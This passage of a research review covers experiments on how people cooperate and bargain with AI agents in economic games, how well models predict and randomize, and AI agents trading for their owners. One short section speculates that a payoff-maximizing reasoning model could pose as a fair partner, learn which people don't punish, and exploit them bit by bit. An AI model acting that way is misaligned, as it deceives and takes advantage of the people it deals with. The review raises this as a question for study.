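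The participants' choices in this experiment also affected other people. Von Schenk and colleagues had found that people reciprocate more when a human receives the machine's payoff. The newer result suggests that a human beneficiary doesn't fully remove the penalty, which matters for any agent that bargains on someone's behalf.

Dvorak and colleagues found no adverse reaction when participants were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. Participants seem to have given the uncertain partner the benefit of the doubt, rather than averaging how they would treat a person and how they would treat ChatGPT. Many also delegated their own decisions to ChatGPT, especially when the other side wouldn't find out. They had trouble telling its decisions from human ones, so a principal who hides the use of an agent may well go undetected.

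### Fair, selfish and obliging machines

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to shrink the penalty without hiding that the partner is a machine. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, they review attempts to make machines seem more human. Giving a robot some emotional displays wasn't enough. Presenting the machine as female, or passing it off as a person, reduced the penalty but raises ethical problems, so they varied how the machine behaved instead.

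Their participants, 1,152 students in China, each played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in the spring of 2024, with a new partner each time. Both players got 70 points if they both cooperated and 40 if they both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Before choosing, each player sent the other two messages.

Some students played only with other students. The rest played with one of three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and differing only in a short description of their character. The cooperative agent had instructions to maximize both sides' payoffs and care about its partner's feelings. The selfish agent had instructions to maximize only its own payoff. The fair agent had instructions to put its own payoff first, but also to value fairness and its partner's payoff. In this report's terms, the selfish agent had the goal of a payoff maximizer,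 and the fair agent had social preferences.

Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines. The others knew only that their partners might be either. The table shows how many percentage points lower cooperation was with each agent than between students.

| GPT-4 agent | Students knew it was a machine | Partner could be either |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Cooperative | 16.9 | 6.3 |
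| Selfish | 26.5 | 12.5 |

Both of the fair agent's gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The selfish and cooperative agents had clear gaps when students knew what they were facing. When students were unsure, the selfish agent's gap was still clear, but statistical tests gave conflicting results for the cooperative agent's.

The selfish agent often defected, so part of its gap reflects its own play. More surprisingly, students cooperated less with the cooperative agent than with the fair agent or with each other, even though it almost always cooperated and they knew how reliable it was. They rated its trustworthiness at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for the fair agent and −0.6 for other students. But they thought it the least intelligent of the four kinds of partner, and perceived intelligence predicted cooperation with machines much better than perceived trustworthiness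 did.

The payoffs don't explain why students defected on the cooperative agent. Defecting earned 10 points more if the partner cooperated and 30 more if the partner defected, so students had less to gain by defecting on this agent than on any other partner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agent resembled a typical human cooperator, who is usually willing to cooperate but defects if she expects to be the only one cooperating. Students may have applied the same norm to the fair agent as to people, but treated the cooperative agent as something to use. When asked to guess how often other participants cooperated, students who had played the fair agent gave the highest estimates.

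Students still treated even the fair agent somewhat differently from a human partner. It reached an agreement to cooperate in 87.5 percent of its games, significantly more often than pairs of students did, but students broke their promises to it more often than they broke promises to each other. The near-human cooperation rate therefore seems to result from these two differences roughly offsetting each other.

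The main comparison is also weakened by differences between the groups. Among the students who knew what their partners were, those who played people, the cooperative agent or the selfish agent were all in Kunming. Those who played the fair agent were in Xi'an. They played about two months before the human comparison group, and more of them were women. If the Xi'an students were more cooperative to begin with, the fair agent would look better than it was. When students were unsure about their partners, however, the human and fair groups were both in Xi'an, and the gap between them was only 2.2 points. Students in that version generally recognized the agents as machines when asked afterward. So the result for the fair agent is probably real, but a repeat with random assignment in one place would make it much more convincing.

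An agent can also win more cooperation from people without earning more. If 70 percent of people cooperated with the fair agent, about 47 percent would cooperate with the selfish one, whose rate was 22.7 points lower.

- An agent that always cooperated and met 70 percent cooperation would average 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52 points.
- An agent that always defected and met 47 percent cooperation would average 0.47 × 80 + 0.53 × 40 = 59 points.

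With a gap of this size, the defector earns more than the constant cooperator at any starting rate we assume. The real fair agent occasionally defected, which would narrow the difference somewhat. A principal who cares only about money and whose agent meets each person once could therefore prefer the selfish agent, even though people cooperate with it much less.

### What a conversation changes

When people interact with an agent repeatedly, they can learn how it reacts, and the agent can also tell them. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to anything. Before chatbots could converse freely, Crandall and colleagues (2018) gave a machine a set of ready-made messages to send during repeated games. Anwar and Georgalos report that this roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it to about the level of human pairs.

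Anwar and Georgalos tested such conversations in British university laboratories between March and June 2026. Their 234 participants each played seven prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80 percent chance after each round that the game would continue. Most participants played GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, and knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. The model started each game with no memory of earlier ones. One group couldn't chat with it, a second chatted once before each game, and a third chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another participant.

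| Partner | Chat | Participants' cooperation | Rounds in which both sides cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before each game | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% | 69% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 points, and further chats added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in roughly 90 percent or more of games in every group, so the difference came from the people. Cooperation broke down in 64 percent of games without chat, compared with 27 to 32 percent with chat. In nearly all the breakdowns without chat, the person defected first.

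Those early defections probably cost participants money. The researchers estimate from participants' choices that about 40 percent of those who couldn't chat always defected. The AI's play looked mostly like tit-for-tat, and as calculated earlier, steady cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat than constant defection does. When participants could chat, constant defection almost disappeared. The AI used the chat to say how it would respond to cooperation and defection, and then mostly did what it said.

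With chat before every round, participants cooperated 8.4 points more with the AI than with another person. The difference is borderline statistically significant and shrinks to 3 points in the last three games, so the safest reading is that participants cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a person.

The kind of cooperation may have differed, however. Against a person, an estimated 40 percent of participants played tit-for-tat, the most common strategy. Against the AI, the estimated share playing tit-for-tat was zero, and the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally, at 40 percent compared with 15 percent against a person.

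This contrast is less certain than it sounds. A tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator behave identically until someone defects. When participants chatted with the AI before every round, only 16 percent of rounds came after a defection, so the researchers had few chances to tell the two apart. The difference in unconditional cooperation could also be due to chance (p = 0.062), though the evidence for the drop in tit-for-tat is much stronger.

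People also talked differently to the AI than to each other. Messages between participants had a median length of two words and never included a threat. With the AI, people reasoned more about payoffs and about whether they could rely on what it said, though the researchers note that they may have been copying the AI's own long, strategic messages. Participants almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out threats to punish only about half the time.

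We can't tell from this experiment whether conversation removes the machine penalty. No group played another person without chat, so we don't know whether there was a penalty to remove. An earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) doesn't provide a fair baseline, even though it used the same basic payoffs. Human pairs without chat cooperated only 26 percent of the time in that experiment, far less than the 49 percent with the AI, but one action in ten came through as its opposite, which makes cooperation riskier.

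The comparison between partners also mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the partner's behavior. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, and human partners were less dependable. The AI's better play could easily hide a penalty of several points, as in the example with 15 and 20 points. The groups also differed in location and chat time. Participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster and had two minutes before each round, or three minutes before each game. Those who chatted with people were in Birmingham and had 40 seconds. The group that couldn't chat was also in Birmingham, but a difference between student populations is unlikely to explain a 35-point jump.

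### When nobody can single out the machine

To isolate the effect of calling a partner an AI, researchers have to keep the partner's behavior the same whether they call it an AI or a person. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) did this with a public goods game. Each group had three people and one simple program, which the researchers introduced as a person in some groups and as an AI in others. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Players had 100 tokens per round for ten rounds, and each contributed token paid 0.375 tokens to every member. After each round, they saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

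The 236 participants started by contributing about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, as people usually do in this game. The label made almost no difference, with average contributions in the two conditions only 0.4 tokens apart. A test that the researchers added after registering their plan ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. About a fifth of the participants doubted what they had been told about their group, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusion.

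Participants' contributions tracked what they and the others had given in the previous round. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that people follow the group's behavior rather than a partner's label. But participants barely reacted to the program's behavior either. A program that contributed everything added 37.5 tokens to each person's earnings each round, yet groups with this program gave about as much as groups whose program contributed nothing. People may have hardly noticed what the fourth player did, which would help explain why it didn't matter to them whether that player was a human or a program.

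Participants also had no way to treat the AI differently from the people. Anyone who held back a token to avoid helping the AI would also have denied 0.375 tokens to each of two people. Mutzner and colleagues make a related point about the human majority, describing an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which people who believed that all their partners were machines did cooperate less. Letting group members punish one another raised cooperation, but the gap closed only when they could also reward one another.

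### Expecting a machine to be clever and kind

People have their own expectations of what a machine will do. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played the guessing game from the first section, where the target is two-thirds of the average. The equilibrium is zero, but the best guess depends on what the others choose. The students played in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

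Their average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the language models, and the share who guessed exactly zero rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the 11 students who guessed zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four said they expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would pick the same number and share the prize. The last expected the models to cooperate at least with each other.

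The students were wrong about these particular models. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50, which a player who thinks even one step ahead would avoid. No student lost the prize because of this mistake, since any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. If a student guesses 0, for example, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

Some of the shift might have come from practice, since every student faced people before the models. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people came first, before the students had any practice. Without that session, the difference in average guesses falls to 4 points and could be due to chance. The rise in zero guesses, from 6 to 17 percent, holds up somewhat better but is also no longer clearly significant.

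If people expect machines to play the equilibrium, an equilibrium player will do better against them than it has against unsuspecting people. In the guessing game, such expectations bring people closer to the equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent doesn't benefit when people think it will be kind. Yasseri and colleagues describe this as a possible imbalance in reciprocity, where people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. That fits what Karpus and colleagues found, as well as the behavior of the students who trusted the cooperative GPT-4 agent and then broke their promises to it.

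### Why the penalty comes and goes

Whether the game is repeated probably explains much of the disagreement. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish person defects whatever she believes about her partner, so reassuring her that a machine is reliable doesn't give her a reason to cooperate. People cooperate in that game only if something other than money moves them, such as guilt, a promise or a norm, and machines seem to evoke these less strongly.

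In an open-ended game, she can have reason to cooperate without feeling anything for the machine. As the earlier calculation showed, even a modest chance that her partner reciprocates rather than always defects can make tit-for-tat earn more than constant defection. She lacks only information about the partner, which a short chat can supply. This would explain why one conversation was enough, and why so many people defected on a cooperative AI when they couldn't talk to it.

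Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected from the AI, so this remains a guess, and they name beliefs as the obvious thing to measure next. They also cite an experiment by Niszczota and colleagues (2025) in which communication raised cooperation with language models even in one-shot games, so it must do more than correct beliefs about future rounds. Perhaps people feel bound by a promise even to a machine. But in the Chinese experiment, everyone could chat, and the cooperative agent still faced a 17-point gap. So conversation alone doesn't reliably close the gap when people meet an agent only once.

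Disclosing that a partner is an AI seems to matter when people can act on it. Participants treated ChatGPT worse when they knew it was deciding, but not when they were unsure. In the public goods game, they knew that one member was an AI but could not single it out. An agent that bargains one-on-one and is openly identified as an AI is more exposed to worse treatment than the AI in either of these cases.

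The fair GPT-4 agent doesn't fit this account well, because people met it only once, knew it was a machine and still cooperated with it about as much as with each other. Either its occasional refusals to cooperate made people treat it more like a person, or the difference between the two cities made its results look better than they were. This matters to builders because a machine could get even strangers to treat it like a person through its behavior if the first explanation is right, but would need a continuing relationship if the second is.

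### A maximizer that people know for longer

None of these experiments had people play a capable payoff maximizer for long. The selfish GPT-4 agent tried to maximize its own payoff, but it played each person only once, so it had nothing to gain from building a relationship. GPT-5.2 could reason and played open-ended games, but it opened with cooperation and rarely defected first. Its games averaged a little over four rounds, and sessions averaged less than 40 minutes.

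A reasoning model instructed to earn as much as possible might behave quite differently over weeks. It could cooperate for as long as that was profitable, learn which people don't follow through on their threats, and exploit those people a little at a time. Participants carried out only about half of their threats, so it may have many chances to do this. Until it first defected, it could look exactly like a fair agent.

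People might respond to an agent that cheats them by punishing it, by forgiving it as they forgive small lapses in other software, or by trusting all machines less. To find out, researchers would have to have the same people deal with the same agent repeatedly over a long period, with real money at stake. They would also need a fair agent for comparison, and some groups who saw the same behavior but were told their partner was human. Without those groups, they couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the machine or just to being cheated.

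## Which kind of agent predicts people better, and which can people predict?

Supporters of human-like agents often say that these agents predict people well and are predictable to people. Either can be true without the other. A good poker player, for example, predicts her opponents well but is hard for them to predict. Predicting people well helps an agent earn more from them. Being predictable helps it coordinate with a partner, but also helps an opponent exploit it.

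### Using your own response as a forecast

Suppose an agent has to guess whether a stranger will refuse an offer of 2 out of 10. If the agent would refuse that offer itself, it can guess that the stranger would too. This shortcut takes almost no computation and works even in games with no data, provided the agent reacts as people do. An equilibrium player that used this shortcut would expect the stranger to accept any positive amount.

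People may forecast each other's play by imagining a few quick games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 238 people to estimate how board games would end before playing them. The 121 games were mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe. The researchers then compared people's estimates with those of several simulated players. The simulated player that fit best looks only one move ahead, favors moves that extend its own line or block the opponent's, chooses with some randomness, and plays out about six imaginary games before giving an estimate.

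The table shows how much of the variation in people's estimates each simulation explained, from 0 to 1. It also shows how well each simulation's estimates matched the result of perfect play in the 78 games where the researchers could work out that result.

| Simulated player | Fit to people's estimates | Fit to perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Looks one move ahead | 0.81 | 0.69 |
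| Looks about five moves ahead | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Searches even more intensively | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The players that search deeper are stronger but predict people less well, and this was also true for actual moves. When 302 people played some of these games for the first time, the one-move simulation gave their moves about 1.7 times the probability that the five-move simulation did. It also came closer to the forecasts of 314 other people, who watched recordings and guessed the next move. One shallow model therefore describes both how beginners play and how they expect other beginners to play, as we would expect if people predict others by asking what they would do themselves. The model fit less well in some unusual games, such as those where completing a line loses.

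Language models show a similar tradeoff. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the outcomes of the same 121 games. Estimates from o1 and o3 were closer than GPT-4's to both people's estimates and perfect play. GPT-5's estimates fit perfect play better than o3's did (0.82 versus 0.71), but they fit people's estimates less well. People's estimates fit perfect play at only 0.62. A model that judges games better than people do will mispredict people's judgments if it uses its own judgments as the prediction.

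### A model of people inside a different agent

But an agent can predict how people will play without playing that way itself. A chess coach can predict a beginner's blunders without making them. The successful agents in Overcooked, Diplomacy and Kraus's negotiations learned how people play from data, then chose their own responses.

Even an agent that imitates people perfectly can mispredict them if it assumes they will do what it would do, because people may treat it differently from how they treat each other. In the American trust game described earlier, an agent that predicted its partners' behavior from what it would do if a person trusted it would have overestimated how often they shared by 41 percentage points.

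If the forecast can come from a separate model, the practical question is how good a model of people builders can get. In his review of studies that compare models with people, Teo argues that neither giving language models personas nor fine-tuning them on human responses (training them further on those responses) has closed the gap with people. He writes human play as

human choice = strategic answer + δ,

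where δ is a systematic deviation that arises because people can't do the full calculation. In well-known games, he argues, language models retrieve the strategic answer from their training text and so have a δ of about zero.

The second part of this argument looks too strong. GPT-3.5 often cooperates in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where the textbook answer is to defect, so models clearly deviate from the textbook too, even if they do so differently from people. Teo also cites evidence that fine-tuning helps models predict people. One model trained on responses from past social science experiments matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent better than the model it started from, and 15 percent better than GPT-4o. An agent can benefit from forecasts like these even when they are far from perfect.

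The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a Llama model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. In many of those experiments, people worked alone on tasks such as gambles and memory tests, so Centaur may not predict bargaining well.

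*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce people's overall cooperation patterns in games without being given personas. It also preregisters predictions for versions of the games that people haven't played yet. These predictions are about populations, and an agent that bargains with one person also needs to know how far that person differs from the average.

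Telling a strong model to think like a beginner may not be enough. In the board game study, o3 could follow instructions to judge games more like a perfect player, but GPT-5 was harder to steer toward beginners' judgments. Builders who use a very strong model may therefore need a separate predictor trained on human choices.

### Acting on a forecast

A language model can correctly predict another player's moves and still fail to use those predictions when choosing its own. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 70B Chat, an older model from Meta, play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. When asked, the model correctly predicted 92 percent of the opponent's moves. Acting on those predictions would have earned it about 0.88 points per round, but it earned 0.14. A simple program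 that counted past moves earned 0.92.

Several of the tested models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is the equilibrium strategy, which does not use what a model has learned about its opponent.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in a coordination game called the battle of the sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Suppose each gets 10 points for a shared evening at their own favorite, 7 at the other's favorite, and nothing if they go to different places. People who play this repeatedly often take turns, which earns each of them an average of 8.5 points per evening.

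GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, even when paired with a simple program that took turns. With the payoffs above, it would meet its partner every second evening and average 5, so its refusal to take turns would lower its own score as well as its partner's.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onward. When it predicted the same game as an outside observer, it did so from round 3. The researchers then had GPT-4 make a prediction before each of its own choices, and it began to take turns from round 6. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 adds games with people, and GPT-4 coordinated with them more successfully when it made a prediction first.

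Later models didn't all have this problem. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that in repeated battle-of-the-sexes games, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the final rounds and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. To judge whether an agent understands people, builders should therefore look at how it uses its forecasts as well as how accurate they are.

### What a known objective tells you

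A payoff maximizer is easiest to predict when one action is best whatever the partner does. If you know that an agent maximizes only its own money, you know it will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An agent that imitates humans is harder to predict in that game, because it will cooperate perhaps half the time.

Knowing the objective helps much less in the battle of the sexes, which has three equilibria that are all consistent with perfectly selfish, perfectly rational players. In one, both choose football, and in another, both choose ballet. In the third, each picks their own favorite with probability 10/17, which makes the other's two options equally good (7 × 10/17 = 10 × 7/17). The players then meet only 48 percent of the time and earn about 4.1 each on average.

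A maximizer's choice also depends on its beliefs, which its partner usually can't see. GPT-4's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much beliefs can affect behavior. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. But when Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. An observer who didn't know GPT-4 had been told this would have had little reason to expect the change.

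### Randomizing on purpose

In some games, an equilibrium player has to be unpredictable. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this with a game called asymmetric matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right, and each cell lists Row's prize and then Column's, in dollars:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10k, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

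The number k sets how much Row wins at the top left. Row wants to land on the diagonal (Top and Left, or Bottom and Right), and Column wants to avoid it. At any fixed pair of actions, one player would rather switch, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomize.

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 10p + 20(1 − p) from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right. If one of these were larger, Column would always choose that action, and Row could exploit this. In equilibrium they must be equal, which gives p = 1/2. Row's mix therefore depends only on Column's prizes.

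Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects 10kq + 10(1 − q) from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom. Setting these equal gives q = 1/k, which depends only on Row's prizes. If k rises from 2 to 8, Row should still play Top half the time, but Column should play Left 12.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. If Row plays Top more often to chase the bigger prize, a Column player who anticipates this will avoid Left.

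In the original experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 percent of Row players chose Top when k was 8. Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). With reasoning turned on, all six chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, close to the human rate.

As Column, most of the models played Left less often when k rose from 2 to 4, but four of them barely changed when it rose to 8. GPT-6 Luna played Left less often with each increase, but still too often, at 23 percent instead of 12.5. Nemotron hardly responded to k.

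Reasoning didn't produce the equilibrium mix of actions. In every Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 reply that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then chose Top because it had to pick something.

That isn't obviously a mistake in a single game, because Top and Bottom earn Row the same payoff if Column plays the equilibrium. It becomes a problem when many copies of an agent pick the same move. If Row always plays Top at k = 8, Column can always play Right and earn 20 instead of the equilibrium 15. Row then gets 10 instead of 18.75.

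The models also had trouble randomizing when they were given the strategy. Foster told them to choose one letter with a given probability and the other otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models picked the more likely letter almost every time. Qwen3.8's average error doubled with reasoning, from 9 to 18 percentage points.

Access to a random number generator reduced the error to between 1 and 3 points for every model. In the matching-pennies game, however, the models could decide whether to use it, and some rarely did:

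| Model | Used the generator when k was 4 or 8 | Average distance from equilibrium frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nearly always | 2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (k = 8 only) | 12.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 19.1 points |

Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied the choices of the last four models in the table could earn 4 to 14 percent more against them than the equilibrium payoff. Any gain against Haiku and Luna was too small to distinguish from zero. The prompt didn't include instructions to maximize earnings or to randomize, so a clearer prompt might help. A builder who knows the right probabilities can also specify them and have the agent use the generator.

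### Less varied than people and slower to adapt

Models can be easier to predict than people even when they aren't playing an equilibrium, because they stick to fewer habits. Zheng and colleagues had six models from 2024 and early 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against each other. After a loss, many usually switched to the move their last one beats, such as from scissors to paper. GPT-4o and o1 did this more than 70 percent of the time. People used a wider mix of habits.

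The researchers then paired the models with two simple bots. One usually repeated a winning move, and after a loss switched to the move that beats its last one. On average, models finished 4.5 wins ahead of it over 50 rounds. The other bot usually did the following:

- after a win, it switched to the move that its last move would have beaten;
- after a loss, it repeated its move.

The models' habit made them lose badly to this second bot. Suppose the bot wins with rock against scissors. It then plays scissors while the model plays paper, so the bot wins again. Next the bot plays paper while the model plays rock, and the bot wins a third time. The models finished 6.4 wins behind on average, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished 20 behind. People adjusted to each bot and beat both.

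In the prisoner's dilemma, when the chance of another round rose from 50 to 75 percent, people's cooperation also rose, from 27 to 38 percent, but the models' average stayed at 38 percent. Claude 3.5 also responded differently to two descriptions of the same game. It cooperated 37.5 percent of the time when told that the game had one round, but always cooperated when told that the chance of another round was zero.

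In a 2026 study with 360 combinations of model size and settings, Teo found even more rigid play in Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. In the public goods game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. When asked hypothetical questions, the largest model said it would give roughly 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token it was told the others gave, much like a typical human cooperator. But in the repeated game, it nearly always kept contributing its usual amount even in an announced final round.

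In the guessing game, the largest Qwen model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising the temperature of smaller models spread their guesses around one typical answer, whereas human guesses cluster around several. Combining different versions of the model came closer to the human spread. A builder who wants a population of agents as varied as people would therefore need to vary the agents themselves, not just their temperature.

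These findings don't apply to every current model. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections in Affonso's games show that it took the stage of the game into account.

### Predictable to whom?

An agent can be predictable to an analyst but not to an ordinary partner. The analyst can read the agent's prompt, run the same model thousands of times and tabulate its choices, while the partner sees a few moves and has to guess the rest from experience.

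Foster's game with k = 2 is an extreme case. As Row, Gemma 4 with reasoning chose whichever action came first in its prompt in all 1,440 replies. It chose Top half the time only because Foster varied the order. An analyst with the prompt could have predicted every choice, while a partner who couldn't see it would have done no better than chance. This is bad for a principal because determined opponents can exploit the agent, while well-meaning partners still can't coordinate with it. Opponents can also use what they learn from one copy against other copies with the same model and a similar prompt.

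An analyst, by contrast, can learn a human imitator's average offer, but can't say what it will offer next if it reproduces people's full spread of choices. A partner can predict it about as accurately as she predicts people, by asking herself what she would do in its place. In the board game study by Collins and colleagues, the simulation that looked five moves ahead often favored moves that beginners found counterintuitive. People would probably struggle to predict an agent that played that way, but the study didn't test this, because participants only had to predict other people.

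People's intuitions about machines haven't been very reliable either, as the students who overestimated ChatGPT and Claude in Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game showed.

However, an agent doesn't have to resemble people to be predictable. GPT-5.2 made itself predictable by announcing its strategy and mostly sticking to it. Partners can understand and check a rule like tit-for-tat whether the builder chose it for fairness or for profit. A payoff maximizer can announce the same rule, but unless the last round is known, its partner can't tell when it will decide that following the rule no longer maximizes its payoff.

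## What happens when agents bargain for their owners?

In most of the experiments so far, nobody was poorer if an AI agent gave points away. But an agent that bargains for its owner is spending the owner's money. If it sells his bicycle for $40 when the buyer would have paid $60, he loses $20 and may never find out. For the owner, a fair agent has to make enough extra deals to make up for the worse prices, unless he is happy to pay for fairness.

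### One trading game for people, maximizers and language models

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three kinds of players bargain under the same conditions. Each game has three players and two, three or four colors of chips, and each player starts with 10 chips of every color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other color, each player has a private value per chip, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing to swap chips of one color for chips of another, until each has made three proposals. If both of the other players accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. A player's surplus is how much trading raises the value of her chips.

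Suppose Ann values blue chips at $0.90 each and Bob values them at $0.20. Each blue chip Bob trades to Ann creates $0.70 in value, and the number of green chips she gives him in return determines how they split it.

| Ann gives | Bob gives | Ann gains | Bob gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 green | 10 blue | $4.00 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| 5 green | 10 blue | $6.50 | $0.50 | $7.00 |
| 10 green | 6 blue | $0.40 | $3.80 | $4.20 |

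The second trade is much worse for Bob than the first but creates just as much value if he accepts it. The third is generous to Bob but creates less value, because Ann has traded away all her green chips and has none left to offer for his last four blue ones.

In the experiment, 216 people in the United States played 144 games and kept their surplus in dollars. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game, then played from the same starting positions. Every group contained only one kind of player. A Bayesian agent lists the values the other players might have and rules out those that don't fit the trades they accept and refuse. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, so it is a payoff maximizer that looks only one trade ahead.

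| Players | Share of the largest possible total surplus | Usual proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they offer; often refused |
| People | 54–69% | About one chip for one; refused less often |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Little gain or even a loss for the proposer; usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Similar to GPT-4o's |

The ranges cover the three versions of the game, and one range covers both people and GPT-4o. With three colors, GPT-4o reached 62 percent and people reached 59 percent.

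The maximizers did best even though others often refused their offers. This seems to contradict the failures of Kraus's equilibrium agents, but a refusal in this game doesn't end the talks, and the proposer learns something from it about the other players' values. The maximizers also had ideal partners, because a Bayesian agent accepts any trade that earns it money. Nobody in its group would turn down Bob's $0.50 out of anger, though people might well do so. Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect these agents to do as well in real negotiations, especially where trust matters.

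GPT-4o's result may also mislead an owner. It matched people on total surplus, but its proposals left most of the gain to whoever accepted them, and some of the language models' proposals offered as many as five chips for one. When all three players are this generous, what each gives away is roughly balanced by what it receives, but a single generous agent among hard bargainers would get no generous offers in return. GPT-4o also often committed its chips early and then couldn't take better trades later.

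People who said they had tried to cooperate did no better or worse than those who said they had tried to maximize profit. Both language models date from May 2024 and had fairly simple prompts. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

### Real goods and a better agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for their owners. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the office's chat system without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

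Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants exchanged goods based on one of the all-Opus runs, and learned which run counted only after completing a survey.

Owners with the stronger agent, Opus, did better than owners with Haiku. In the mixed runs, they completed about two more deals each. For the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller did, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was about $20, so each effect was 12 to 13 percent of that. If the two effects add up, an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. One buyer paid $38 for a broken folding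 bike when Haiku sold it and $65 for the same bike when Opus sold it.

Most owners couldn't tell that they had done worse. Participants rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages could hide unfair deals, since deals that were unfair to sellers could offset deals that were unfair to buyers. But people were about equally satisfied with either model's deals. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

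The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agent ran on. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first," while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking price, the $6 difference was no longer significant.

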